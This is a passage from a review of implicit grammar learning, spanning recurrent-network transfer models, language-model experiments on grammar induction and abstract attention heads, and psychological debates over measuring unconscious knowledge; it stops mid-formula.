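Dienes, Altmann and Gao offered a different solution in 1999. They added a layer between the input and the hidden units, so that the network first translates each symbol into an internal code:

*e*ₜ = *f*(*D* *x*ₜ)

*h*ₜ = *f*(*A* *e*ₜ + *B* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *a*)

Here *x*ₜ is the current symbol and *h*ₜ the internal state, as before, and *D* is a further table of weights. The network still makes its predictions from *h*ₜ. The tables *A* and *B* are the core. They apply to the internal code, so they are not tied to any one set of letters. The method has three steps:

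1. **Train.** The network learns to predict strings in the old letters, adjusting all its weights.
2. **Freeze.** The program fixes the weights in *A* and *B*.
3. **Remap.** The network receives strings in new letters, which have their own input and output units. It adjusts only the weights between those units and the core.

After training on the small grammar, the core might represent that the opening letter determines which of two other letters can repeat. When the letters changed, the network would only have to find internal codes that worked with the existing core for M, K, B and the other new letters, without relearning this rule. New strings that followed the old grammar should be easier to fit than strings that broke it, so the network would predict them better.

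According to Cleeremans and Dienes, the network reproduced several features of human transfer to within the margin of error of the human data, over a fairly wide range of settings. Altmann and Dienes then applied the network to the infant experiment, where its predictions were closer to the correct syllables for the trained pattern than for the other pattern.

This counters the claim that networks without variables can never generalize beyond the symbols they trained on, since no part of the network explicitly compares the first syllable with the third. But Marcus was right that an ordinary recurrent network fails, and for the reason he gave. The modified network succeeds only by learning during the test. It needs repeated training on the new symbols before it can predict them, whereas an adult who has grasped the ABA pattern can accept *wo fe wo* on first hearing. Redington and Chater had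 suggested that people also do part of their learning during the test. The network may therefore be a reasonable model of letter-change experiments, but it is a poor model of someone who simply applies a rule.

The network also depends on the researchers to give the new symbols separate units in advance and to decide which weights to freeze and when. Alhama and Zuidema ask what would make these decisions in a real learner. Cleeremans and Dienes themselves call the freezing "simplistic". Alhama and Zuidema add that in the infant simulation, the network received different codes for the pauses before and after a sentence, which gave it more information about position than competing models had.

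The result also depends on how the network is scored. Altmann and Dienes measured how close the whole set of output values was to the correct set. Marcus looked at which syllable had the highest value, and found that it sometimes fit one pattern and sometimes the other. The network was somewhat sensitive to the trained pattern, but not enough to produce it reliably.

In 2002, Altmann showed that freezing weights is not essential. He trained a network of the same design on 10,000 simple English-like sentences before giving it the infant task, and left every weight free to change. It again predicted the trained pattern better than the untrained one. Earlier experience with sequences may therefore partly replace a frozen core, although this network also saw the test items many times.

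Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a recurrent network on 120 syllables to detect whether each syllable matched the one before. The network then learned to distinguish ABA from ABB patterns in new syllables. But its training included the right answers and examples of both patterns, while the infants had heard only one pattern and received no feedback.

Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus made the most direct comparison. Their first network could not detect repetition and failed. Their second succeeded by keeping the last five syllables in short-term memory and checking whether the current syllable matched any of them. This result fits the evidence that people mainly transfer repetition. But the second network was built with the ability that the experiment was meant to explain, so the result leaves open how a learner would acquire it. A transformer's attention step can relate a token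 to any earlier one, so the failure of these small networks does not show that language models would fail.

### Learning fragments and patterns together

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes*, also object that the frozen core may preserve learned responses specific to the old symbols along with the general structure. They propose two parallel networks. One predicts the next position in a reaction-time task, and the other predicts whether that position will repeat an earlier one. A final layer combines their predictions.

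The two networks correspond to two kinds of knowledge that experimenters can separate. Suppose the trained sequence contains the positions 3-4-2, which are all different and so have the pattern ABC. Of two new sequences, 3-4-1 has the same pattern and 3-4-3 has the pattern ABA. Someone who has learned only fragments should find both equally unfamiliar, while someone who has also learned the pattern should respond faster to 3-4-1. Wang and colleagues report that people implicitly learn both fragments and patterns, and that the double network can reproduce this. However, they told the second network which outcomes counted as repetitions, so this model doesn't explain how people come to notice repetitions either.

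*Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences* (Wu, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) studied longer patterns and a complete change of symbols. Participants watched 12-item sequences made up of two colors and then reproduced them from memory. For one group the colors always followed the pattern XYYY YYXX XXYX, for another they followed XXXY YXXY YYYX, and for a control group the order was random. The two colors varied from trial to trial. After 40 trials, all groups switched without notice to sequences in two colors that had not occurred in training.

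People who had trained on a pattern recalled new sequences with the same pattern 16 percentage points better than the control group did. A model that converts colors into Xs and Ys before forming chunks accounted for 41 percent of the variation in average recall during this phase. A model that formed chunks from the actual colors accounted for 8 percent, and one that learned only transitions between colors accounted for 5 percent. Chunking and abstraction can therefore work together, since in the most successful model people store chunks of abstract symbols.

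Trained participants also did 5 points better than the control group on the pattern they had not practiced, whereas the model did slightly worse on it than it did without the training. The participants may have learned something more general, such as to look for a pattern. They were trying to memorize the sequences and earned bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment does not show that people abstract in this way without intending to.

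In a second experiment, most positions in a sequence were fixed, but some could hold any of three colors. Recall during training was 22 points lower with these sequences than in a group that practiced unchanging ones. But, as in other research on varied practice, the harder training improved recall later, when the fixed parts of the sequence changed.

The 12-color patterns, like ABA and ABB, consist entirely of repetitions. Ling and colleagues ruled out repetition in their study of tones, since no test string shared a repetition pattern with any training string. But the syllables stayed the same, so the study did not test transfer to new symbols. A test that changes the symbols and makes repetition useless, as in the choice between MKBF and MBKF, would provide stronger evidence that people can transfer a grammar. Participants would need some way to discover how the new symbols map to the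 old ones, perhaps from a few new strings marked as legal.

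## Grammar learning and transfer in language models

Researchers have given language models several of the tests that psychologists devised for people, and some similar ones. The models often score well, but like people, they can do so by relying on familiar fragments, stored examples or patterns of repetition. How to interpret a score therefore depends on which shortcuts the test allowed.

### Three human experiments as prompts

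In 2025 Ma and Xu repeated three human experiments with two OpenAI models, gpt-4o (a general-purpose model from 2024) and o3-mini (a model from early 2025 trained to reason before it answers). They put all the training material in the prompt.

In one experiment, Ma and Xu adapted Schuler's test of plurals, in which the regular ending is *ka*. They replaced the pictures with short English stories, such as one in which Joy has one *daygin* and her sister has seven *dayginpo*. The models then supplied plurals for six new nouns. When the stories included four exceptions to the *ka* rule, o3-mini used *ka* 75.6 percent of the time. With six exceptions, it used *ka* 56.7 percent of the time. In both cases, it used *ka* about as often as the ending had appeared on plurals in the stories, and Schuler's adults also roughly matched the frequency they had been exposed to. The figures for gpt-4o were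 41.7 and 5.0 percent. Its use of *ka* fell sharply when there were more exceptions, as the children's did, but it used *ka* much less than they did.

The averages hide large differences between runs. In some runs o3-mini always used *ka*, and in others it rarely or never did. One run of each kind would average about 50 percent, so the resemblance to adults does not show that o3-mini tracked how common *ka* was. The adults also varied this way. The 15 runs in each condition used only three orders of the stories, which makes them much weaker evidence than 15 different people.

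The mismatch was clearer with Valian and Coulson's marker language. The models read 24 of its two-phrase sentences and then judged 96 more without feedback. Half of the 96 were illegal. Some of these had words in the wrong order or of the wrong kind, and others paired a marker with a word from the wrong class.

Neither model accepted any illegal sentences, but gpt-4o accepted only about 60 percent of the legal ones, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. When Ma and Xu asked for an explanation, o3-mini often answered that a correct sentence had to match one of the examples. That standard excludes most of the language, because the prompt contained only 24 of the 72 legal sentences (six forms for each of the two phrases, in either order).

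People mostly made the opposite mistake. Nearly four fifths of their errors came from accepting illegal sentences, almost always ones with a mismatched marker. Unlike people, the models did not improve from round to round, and they did no better with frequent markers.

Ma and Xu conclude that both models relied on rigid strategies instead of learning the patterns. This conclusion fits o3-mini better than gpt-4o. When asked, gpt-4o could not identify which markers went with which words or correct a mismatched sentence. Yet it had rejected every mismatched sentence while accepting most of the legal ones, so its judgments reflected the pairings in some way. It may simply have detected that some pairs never occurred in the prompt, which would require knowledge of fragments but not of word classes.

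The models behaved most like people on the two finite-state grammars from Alamia and colleagues' study. They judged 120 strings, a quarter as many as the human participants had, and received feedback after each one. Both models improved over six rounds and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. But each illegal string differed from a legal one by a single letter, and changing one letter often creates a pair that the grammar never produces. The models could therefore have improved just by learning which pairs were legal.

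Ma and Xu suggest that models resemble people in some areas of language and not in others. Feedback could also explain the difference, since the models received it only in the finite-state task. It would have quickly exposed o3-mini's mistake of rejecting every new sentence. No replication with newer models seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether current models show the same mismatches.

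### Legal strings and near misses

A model's answers to questions about a grammar depend partly on how it interprets the instructions. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by giving no instructions. They tested 18 open models from 2022 to 2024, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, none trained to follow instructions. The models either received strings from an invented language in the prompt, separated by marks such as semicolons, or were fine-tuned on the same strings. The researchers then measured the models' loss (the penalty that training minimizes) on new strings.

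A low penalty on legal strings is not enough to show that a model has learned the language, because the penalty for illegal strings that were nearly right also decreased as the number of examples grew. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used a "discriminative test", which checks whether legal strings receive lower penalties than these near misses. They made the near misses by adding, deleting or replacing one token in a legal string, and used a parser to confirm that the result was illegal.

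The score is the chance that a randomly chosen legal string has a lower penalty than a randomly chosen illegal one. Suppose a model trained on the small grammar gives the legal strings TPXS and VXXPS penalties of 0.4 and 0.9, and the illegal strings TPS and TXPS penalties of 0.6 and 1.2. The legal string has the lower penalty in three of the four possible legal-illegal pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

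After fine-tuning on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. Learning from the prompt was much less reliable. With up to 32 examples, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Newer models were not always better. For example, Llama 2 7B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B. Given the same number of strings, fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting, although three models with about 7 billion weights did almost as well from the prompt.

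A model can detect many of the near misses from fragments, even though each contains only one error. In the grammar that Ghosh and colleagues print in full, strings are 30 to 72 digits long and consist of short groups such as 31, 123 and 645. The rules for building these groups allow at most 27 of the 81 possible pairs of neighboring digits, so replacing a digit at random usually creates a pair that the grammar doesn't allow. A model that scores 0.99 has learned the strings very well, but much of what it has learned could be pairs and slightly longer fragments. The grammar also has a fixed number of levels, so it does not test whether a model can handle nesting of arbitrary depth.

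The researchers next changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages without further training. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the language with one changed rule. This is weak evidence of shallow learning, because someone who had mastered the original grammar should also find strings from a very different grammar unlikely. But it shows that learning one of these languages gave the models little general ability to judge similar ones.

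### Completing a pattern in new tokens

The simple recurrent network that Marcus trained could not carry an ABA or ABB pattern over to new syllables. Modern language models do this easily, and researchers have traced part of the process inside them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens. For instance, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the correct completion of "ks ixe" is "ks". The model was correct 95 percent of the time, which associations between particular tokens could not explain.

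Yang and colleagues explain this success in terms of attention heads, of which each layer of a transformer has many. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight according to how well they match, and copies information from those with high weights. The researchers propose that three kinds of head work in sequence:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" link the last token of each finished example to the earlier token that it repeats. They copy that token's position but little about its identity, so "iac" and "ptest" both end up marked as A.
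2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back from the end of the prompt to the last token of each finished example. Both are marked as A, so the heads predict another A.
3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the token that is marked as A in the unfinished example, which is "ks", and the model produces it.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. In "iac ilege iac" the final "iac" is an A, while in "ilege iac iac" it is a B. They copied the activity of selected heads from one run into the other. Copying from early or middle heads shifted the model towards the answer that fit the other rule, even though the final token of the example was the same. In a separate test, they kept the rule the same but swapped the tokens in the unfinished example. In that test, copying from late heads shifted the model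 towards the other token.

As the researchers disabled the most influential heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least influential heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost no heads were left active. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the rule from the activity of the early or middle heads. It was more than 98 percent accurate on prompts made of entirely different tokens.

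The mechanism appears in several model families. Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and other Llama 3.1 models, which also completed the patterns almost perfectly after ten examples. Models in the older GPT-2 family did poorly and showed no robust sign of the early heads. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three families of models and found that they were already active before accuracy was high. Copying the models' internal activity between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on single-example prompts from 17 to 88 percent. For the middle stage, copying worked even between prompts that shared no tokens.

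This is good evidence that a model can represent a pattern separately from the tokens in it, contrary to the claim that a network can learn to do so only if someone builds in variables. But ABA and ABB are repetition patterns, so success on them does not show that a model, or a person, can transfer a grammar. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages when models completed letter-string analogies and word analogies based on synonyms or antonyms, which require more than repetition. However, the heads that mattered for the word analogies were largely different ones. The models seem to reuse a general strategy but not a single mechanism for every abstract relation.

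The separation from tokens is also incomplete, because the output of the early and middle heads still contained some information about which tokens were in the prompt. For each causal analysis in the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. They concluded that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three steps. The middle heads are largely the same ones that produce "function vectors", internal summaries of a task that researchers can insert into another run. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that inserting these vectors can change a model's behavior, but that the effect depends on the prompt's format.

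*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examined how models that accept both images and text match items by relation. Disabling the three most influential attention heads in Gemma 4 26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. When the model reasoned in text before answering, it scored 100 percent with the same heads disabled. Evidence that a head is necessary may therefore apply only to one way of answering.

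### Why some networks develop abstract variables

The difference between GPT-2 and later models could be due to their size, their training data or both. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, separated these possibilities by training networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2 directly on ABA and ABB patterns. Each network saw one complete example and had to finish a second. The networks developed heads like the symbol abstraction heads in large models, so GPT-2's size does not explain why it lacked them.

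To measure abstraction, Li and Webb calculated the average difference between a network's internal activity under the two rules, at the last token of the example. They then added this difference to the activity in new runs. If the network relied on an abstract representation of the rule, its answer should switch to the one that fit the other rule. The frequency of switching depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

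| Vocabulary | Rules | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 0% |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 95% |
| 500 tokens or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The networks with 100 tokens and two rules still answered new prompts correctly, so their scores did not show that they had solved the task without abstract variables. When training continued long after they had mastered the task, the switching rate rose sharply, much like the delayed generalization other researchers had found with arithmetic.

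During training, some tokens appeared only as A and others only as B. A test then swapped these roles, so a network that relied on each token's usual role would answer wrongly. When every token had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 did well on ordinary prompts but failed on reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies succeeded on both.

Surprisingly, the result did not depend on attention, since a plain feedforward network, which has no attention step, also switched its answers 100 percent of the time. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than network design. However, their networks reproduced only the first of the three stages and applied the rule differently from large language models. The task also had very few rules, so it is uncertain how far the conclusion extends to ordinary training text.

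### Logical rules from examples

Psychologists have also studied how people work out a logical rule from examples. This learning is deliberate, since participants know there is a rule to find, but it is more demanding than repetition. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared models with people on 112 such rules. The study was due to appear in the February 2026 issue of the *Journal of Memory and Language*.

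The human participants had seen sets of one to five shapes and learned which of them an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", described, receiving the correct answers after each set. Some rules depended only on an object's own features, such as being a circle or blue, while others depended on the rest of the set, such as being the same color as another object. Loo and colleagues turned the shapes into phrases such as "medium blue rectangle" and gave the models the earlier sets with their correct labels. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects for GPT-4, released in 2023, and Google's Gemma 7B, released in 2024.

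| | Rules about an object's own features | Rules that depend on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

Similar scores can come from different rules. In a second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before labeling each new set. Its final rule fitted every labeled example in only 44.1 percent of cases when the correct rule concerned an object's own features, and in none when the correct rule depended on other objects. GPT-4 tended to list combinations of features from earlier positive examples. When the rule was "same color as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that were not green, which accounted for only 39 percent of the labels. These lists resemble the fragments that people learn from letter strings, because they describe the examples without capturing the relation that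 produced them.

GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96 percent of the time, which Loo and colleagues interpret as evidence that both came from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote each rule before it labeled the objects, so it could have followed its own text. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of how it labels objects when nobody asks for a rule.

The researchers also tested transfer between rules. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B to predict how many people would call each object "wudsy". On new lists of objects, the tuned model explained 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, more than the best earlier model, a program with built-in logical operators. When they left 20 of the 112 rules out of the fine-tuning, the fit on those 20 was not significantly different. But fine-tuning made almost no difference on two further rules, about whether an object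 had the most or least common color. These involved a kind of comparison that none of the 112 rules used.

Transfer thus depended on whether the new rule shared logical parts with the old ones. A model that had seen "circle or blue, but not both" could apply what it learned to a related combination of the same parts. Two rules are a small sample of the rules outside the training set. Every rule also used familiar English words for colors, shapes and sizes, so the experiment tests whether models can recombine ideas they already have, which is easier than applying a structure to unfamiliar symbols.

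### How much depends on the tokens

Yang and colleagues drew the random tokens in the ABA and ABB experiments from English tokens in the model's vocabulary, which the model would have encountered in its original training. Li and Webb's networks also completed new combinations of tokens from their training vocabulary. Marcus's objection, however, concerned symbols that a network had never trained on.

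Ghosh and colleagues came closer to that case by writing the same grammars in three alphabets: digits, letters, and tokens that almost never occur in the model's training text. For Qwen 2.5 7B, changing the alphabet affected scores more than changing the grammar did. The model learned least well from the prompt when the tokens were rare. Fine-tuning worked well with all three alphabets, probably because it can adjust the weights for the rare tokens. The frozen-core network of Dienes and colleagues also had to adjust its weights for new symbols before it could use what it had learned.

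This sensitivity to tokens is ambiguous, like people's lower scores with new letters. The model's knowledge of the grammar may not be purely abstract, or the model may have trouble telling the rare symbols apart, much as a person might struggle with strings in an unfamiliar script. The experiment is not a transfer test like those given to people, because the model was trained and tested on the same alphabet each time.

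Models can also handle structure by tracking specific tokens. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such heads, helped by others that match longer stretches of context, can use transitions between the actual tokens in the prompt to learn repeating sequences with several levels of structure. Yang and colleagues found almost no overlap between ordinary induction heads and the symbolic ones. A transformer can therefore contain both token-bound and abstract knowledge of the same sequence, as people seem to when they learn both fragments and repetition patterns.

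The evidence for transfer in models is strongest for repetition patterns in tokens the model already knows. It also supports some transfer to new combinations of familiar logical parts. It is still unknown whether models can transfer a grammar that restricts which symbols may follow which. The choice between MKBF and MBKF would be as useful a test for models as for people. An experimenter could fine-tune a model on the small grammar, give it a few legal strings in the new letters, and compare its judgments with those of a model that received the same strings without first learning the grammar.

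## Knowledge people have but cannot state

Arthur Reber's participants could sort new strings but could not describe the grammar, and he concluded that they had learned it unconsciously. Psychologists have argued about this conclusion ever since. Paul Reber (2013) traces much of the dispute to the need to show that awareness is absent, because nobody can prove a negative.

Researchers also disagree about what makes knowledge conscious. Cleeremans and Dienes describe three views, and each leads to different tests:

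| Knowledge is conscious if a person can | Usual tests |
|---|---|
| express it in several ways | free report, questions about fragments |
| use it or hold it back at will | inclusion and exclusion instructions |
| tell that they have it | confidence ratings, wagers |

The tests can give different results for the same person. Some people with brain damage have blindsight, which means they can correctly say whether an object is moving up or down but have no experience of seeing it. They would pass a test that only required the right answer but fail one that also required them to know that they knew it.

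### Asking about the right knowledge

Reber relied on free report, in which participants describe whatever they think they have learned. This misses a lot, because people may leave out anything they are unsure of or consider trivial, and they may have forgotten some of it before they are asked. They do better with narrower questions. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues found that participants could mark the parts of a string that made it legal or illegal. Perruchet and Pacteau found that participants could say whether the grammar allowed particular pairs of letters.

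Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning and found none of it satisfactory. They set two criteria for any test of awareness. The information criterion requires the questions to be about the knowledge that people actually used. The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, so it should be about as sensitive as the test of performance.

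The small grammar shows why the information criterion matters. Suppose a learner has studied TXS, TPXS, TPPXS, VPS and VXPS and remembers only which pairs of letters occurred. The learner accepts the new string TPPPXS, because all its pairs are familiar, and rejects TVPXS, because TV never occurred. When an experimenter asks for the rules, the learner cannot say that X must come just before the S after an opening T, because they never learned it. The experimenter sees good judgments but no reportable rules, and concludes that the learner knows the rules unconsciously. But if asked whether TV could occur, the learner would have answered correctly and could have explained that this was why they rejected TVPXS.

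Similarly, Arthur Reber and Rhianon Allen noted in a 1978 study that much of what participants could report was about which letter pairs were allowed, but still attributed the participants' success to unconscious knowledge of rules. Perruchet points out in his 2008 review that knowing the pairs was enough to explain the scores.

A test's sensitivity can depend on how motivated people are. In a 1994 study by Jonathan Reed and Peder Johnson, people who took a recognition test after a reaction-time task could not tell parts of the trained sequence from new ones. Shanks and Johnstone repeated the procedure in 1999 but paid participants for each correct answer, and recognition was very good.

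But a sensitive recognition test may also pick up unconscious knowledge. Axel Buchner found in 1994 that after training, people identified legal strings about 200 milliseconds faster than illegal ones as the strings emerged from visual noise. In 2003, Annette Kinder and colleagues made some strings emerge slightly faster than others, and participants more often judged those strings legal. A person might therefore recognize a string because it is easy to read, without remembering it. Because of this problem, some researchers have proposed giving up on demonstrating learning without awareness.

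Tests that do not mention rules are not always more sensitive than tests that do. Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, showed people sequences of abstract shapes and asked them to reproduce new ones from memory. Participants recalled sequences that followed the grammar no better than sequences that broke it. After the experimenters told them there was a pattern, the same people judged sequences correctly 55 to 65 percent of the time. They may have learned the pattern only once they knew to look for it. The recall test was also flawed, because people avoided using the same shape twice and the grammatical sequences contained more repeats.

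### Confidence and wagers

In 1995 Dienes and colleagues proposed two criteria for unconscious knowledge, both based on people's confidence in their own judgments. Knowledge meets the guessing criterion if people score above chance when they believe they are guessing, and the zero-correlation criterion if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Suppose three people each judge whether 100 strings are legal, and half are. After each judgment they say whether they guessed or were sure, and each person says "guess" 40 times.

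| | Right when guessing | Right when sure | Guessing criterion | Zero-correlation criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 26 of 40 (65%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | met | met |
| Person B | 26 of 40 (65%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | met | not met |
| Person C | 20 of 40 (50%) | 51 of 60 (85%) | not met | not met |

Someone who was really guessing would get 26 or more out of 40 right only about 4 percent of the time, so A and B probably know something that they are not aware of knowing. A's confidence does not predict accuracy. B also has some conscious knowledge, because B is more often right when sure. C shows no sign of unconscious knowledge.

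Cleeremans and Dienes conclude that, by both criteria, some of what people learn from artificial grammars and reaction-time tasks is unconscious. Perruchet is not convinced, because he finds no procedure that meets either criterion reliably. In 1997, Dienes and Gerry Altmann tested people on new symbols and found no relation between their accuracy and their confidence, which they rated on a scale from 50 to 100. Richard Tunney and Shanks got the same result with that scale in 2003. But when they offered only two levels of confidence, participants were more confident in their correct answers, so the longer scale had apparently hidden the difference.

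The two criteria are vulnerable to different errors. The zero-correlation criterion is met when a study finds no relation between confidence and accuracy, so a poor confidence scale or a small sample makes it more likely to be met. The guessing criterion requires a score above chance, which is harder to detect in a small sample. But people differ in what they call a guess, and a cautious person may use the word for a faint but conscious hunch.

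Researchers have tried to get around this with wagering, which gives people a reason to use whatever they know. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey had participants bet money on each judgment. People who know when they are right should bet more on those judgments. Participants judged letter strings well but did not place the bets that would have earned them the most. But in 2010 Dienes and Anil Seth found that bets also depend on how much people dislike losing, so someone may bet low despite being fairly sure. They proposed letting people choose between betting on their own answer and betting on a random draw, with nothing to lose either way.

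Confidence ratings and wagers show whether people know that a judgment is right, but not whether they know why. An English speaker can be certain that "a woman reads chapter a" is wrong without being able to explain why. In 2005 Dienes and Ryan Scott had people say whether each judgment came from a guess, intuition, memory or a rule. When someone attributes a confident judgment to intuition, the judgment is conscious, but the knowledge behind it may not be. So Person C could have unconscious knowledge of the grammar without meeting either criterion.

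### Using knowledge at will

In 2001 Destrebecqz and Cleeremans tested whether people could control what they had learned. After training on a reaction-time task, participants produced sequences of key presses under two instructions. Under the inclusion instruction, they tried to reproduce the training sequence, pressing whatever came to mind if they could not remember it. Under the exclusion instruction, they tried to avoid the training sequence.

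Success at inclusion alone could reflect either conscious or unconscious knowledge. Under exclusion, someone who consciously knows the sequence can avoid it, while someone with only unconscious knowledge may keep producing it. Participants who had trained with no pause between their response and the next target produced parts of the training sequence equally often under both instructions. Under exclusion, they did so more often than the baseline.

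This result has not held up well. In 2004 Leonora Wilkinson and Shanks used the same conditions and found that people produced more of the sequence under inclusion than under exclusion. In three experiments, the rate under exclusion never rose above the baseline, even after longer training. It did not fall below the baseline either, though that would be expected if participants could fully avoid what they had learned. Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had also reported that the same group could not recognize the sequence, but they tested recognition after the key-press task, when participants might have forgotten the sequence. When Shanks and colleagues measured recognition and reaction times together in 2003, they found clear recognition.

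There is better evidence that people can use what they have learned without intending to. Adults who start drawing a circle near the bottom usually go clockwise, and those who start near the top usually go counterclockwise. In 2000 Annie Vinter and Perruchet had people practice drawing shapes in the opposite directions. This changed how they drew freely, and the change lasted. Participants may have noticed what they had practiced, but they had no reason to carry it over into their free drawing. Perruchet considers this lack of intention the best-supported sense in which implicit learning is implicit.

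### Amnesia and the number of learning systems

Some researchers believe that implicit learning depends on a different memory system from conscious recollection. The main evidence comes from people with amnesia, who have severe difficulty remembering new facts and events, usually because of damage to the hippocampus and nearby parts of the brain. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, had 13 patients and 14 control participants study letter strings. The patients judged new strings as well as the controls did, but they were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied and at judging new strings when told to compare them with the old ones. Knowlton and Squire (1996) argue that amnesic patients' normal judgments show that conscious memory does not play a material role in the task.

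Kinder and Shanks replied in 2001 that a single system could produce the same results. They simulated amnesia by lowering the learning rate of a simple recurrent network that used the same weights for recognition and grammaticality judgments. Its recognition suffered, while its grammaticality judgments resembled the patients'. Researchers have since produced the same dissociation in healthy people by giving them less time to study the strings. The patients may therefore have a general weakness that some tests reveal more clearly than others. Grammaticality scores are usually only modestly above chance, so they have little room to fall, and a comparison between groups of 13 and 14 will usually miss a difference unless it is large.

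Activity in a brain region during a task does not show that the task depends on that region. *Understanding the Neural Bases of Implicit and Statistical Learning* (Batterink, Paller and Reber, 2019) describes a 2004 imaging study in which test strings with familiar fragments produced more activity in the hippocampus. When fragment familiarity was equal, strings that followed the grammar produced more activity in the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. However, people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, which affect the caudate, learn artificial grammars normally. Knowlton and Squire also found that people with amnesia were sensitive to fragment familiarity, which they should not be if learning fragments required the hippocampus.

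Hippocampal damage can affect statistical learning. In 2014 Anna Schapiro and colleagues tested a patient known as LSJ, who had lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and had damage to nearby areas. LSJ performed poorly at finding regularities in streams of sounds and images. One person's results are weak evidence, because a third or more of healthy participants often fail to score above chance on such tasks. In 2018 Natalie Covington and colleagues studied a larger group of patients, who scored lower than healthy people on average but still above chance. The size of the damage did not reliably predict their scores. Both studies used recognition tests, so the patients may have learned the regularities normally but had trouble recognizing them later. Batterink and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus may contribute to statistical learning without being necessary.

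Researchers who think conscious and unconscious learning are separate systems have also looked for conditions that affect the two in opposite ways. In 1988, Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent had participants try to make a simulated person friendly by choosing attitudes on a 12-step scale from very unfriendly to loving. The simulated person's attitude was two steps below the participant's, give or take one. Participants explained this relation well when the attitude depended on their current choice, but poorly when it depended on their previous choice.

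The experimenters then changed "two steps below" to "two steps above". Participants who were also generating random letters or digits adapted better in the version they could not explain. Without the extra task, participants adapted better in the version they could explain. This would be expected if conscious and unconscious learning were separate systems and only conscious learning needed working memory. But Robin Green and Shanks could not reproduce the result in 1993. They suggested that Hayes and Broadbent had included people who had learned very little before the change.

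Even a reliable result of this kind would not show that learning uses separate systems. Cleeremans and Dienes cite simulations in which David Plaut damaged a single network in different ways. Some damage mainly impaired reading of concrete words, and other damage mainly impaired reading of abstract words, although the network had no separate system for either. Cleeremans and Dienes consider the question of how many systems there are nearly empty unless someone can explain how learning works in each.

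The best evidence for separate processes may come from a faster version of the reaction-time task, in which people have to time their responses to moving cues. Daniel Sanchez and Paul Reber found in 2013 that telling people the full sequence in advance did not affect how well they learned to perform it. Conscious knowledge of a sequence therefore seems to help little in performing it at that speed. But people who learn the sequence through practice may still be aware of it.

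### When an awareness test is too weak

Claims of unconscious learning often depend on a chance-level score on an awareness test. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) examines how much evidence such scores provide, using 73 studies of a task in which people search for a letter T among Ls. People get faster at finding the T in arrangements that repeat, but they often seem unable to recognize those arrangements afterwards.

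Vadillo and colleagues examined 181 statistical tests of awareness and found that 78.5 percent were not significant. Researchers had usually taken such results as evidence that learning was unconscious. But if participants had no awareness, about 95 percent of the tests should have been nonsignificant. In the 96 cases where the effect size could be calculated, the average awareness effect was 0.31 standard deviations. The typical sample had only 16 people, which gives about a 21 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study would need 84 people for an 80 percent chance. Even the nonsignificant tests showed some awareness when pooled, with an average effect of 0.16.

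Some researchers try to solve the problem by analyzing only participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. Vadillo and colleagues show why this fails, using a simulation in which each person has a single memory strength, *s*:

speed gain in milliseconds = 100*s* + 30*e*₁

awareness score = 0.30*s* + *e*₂

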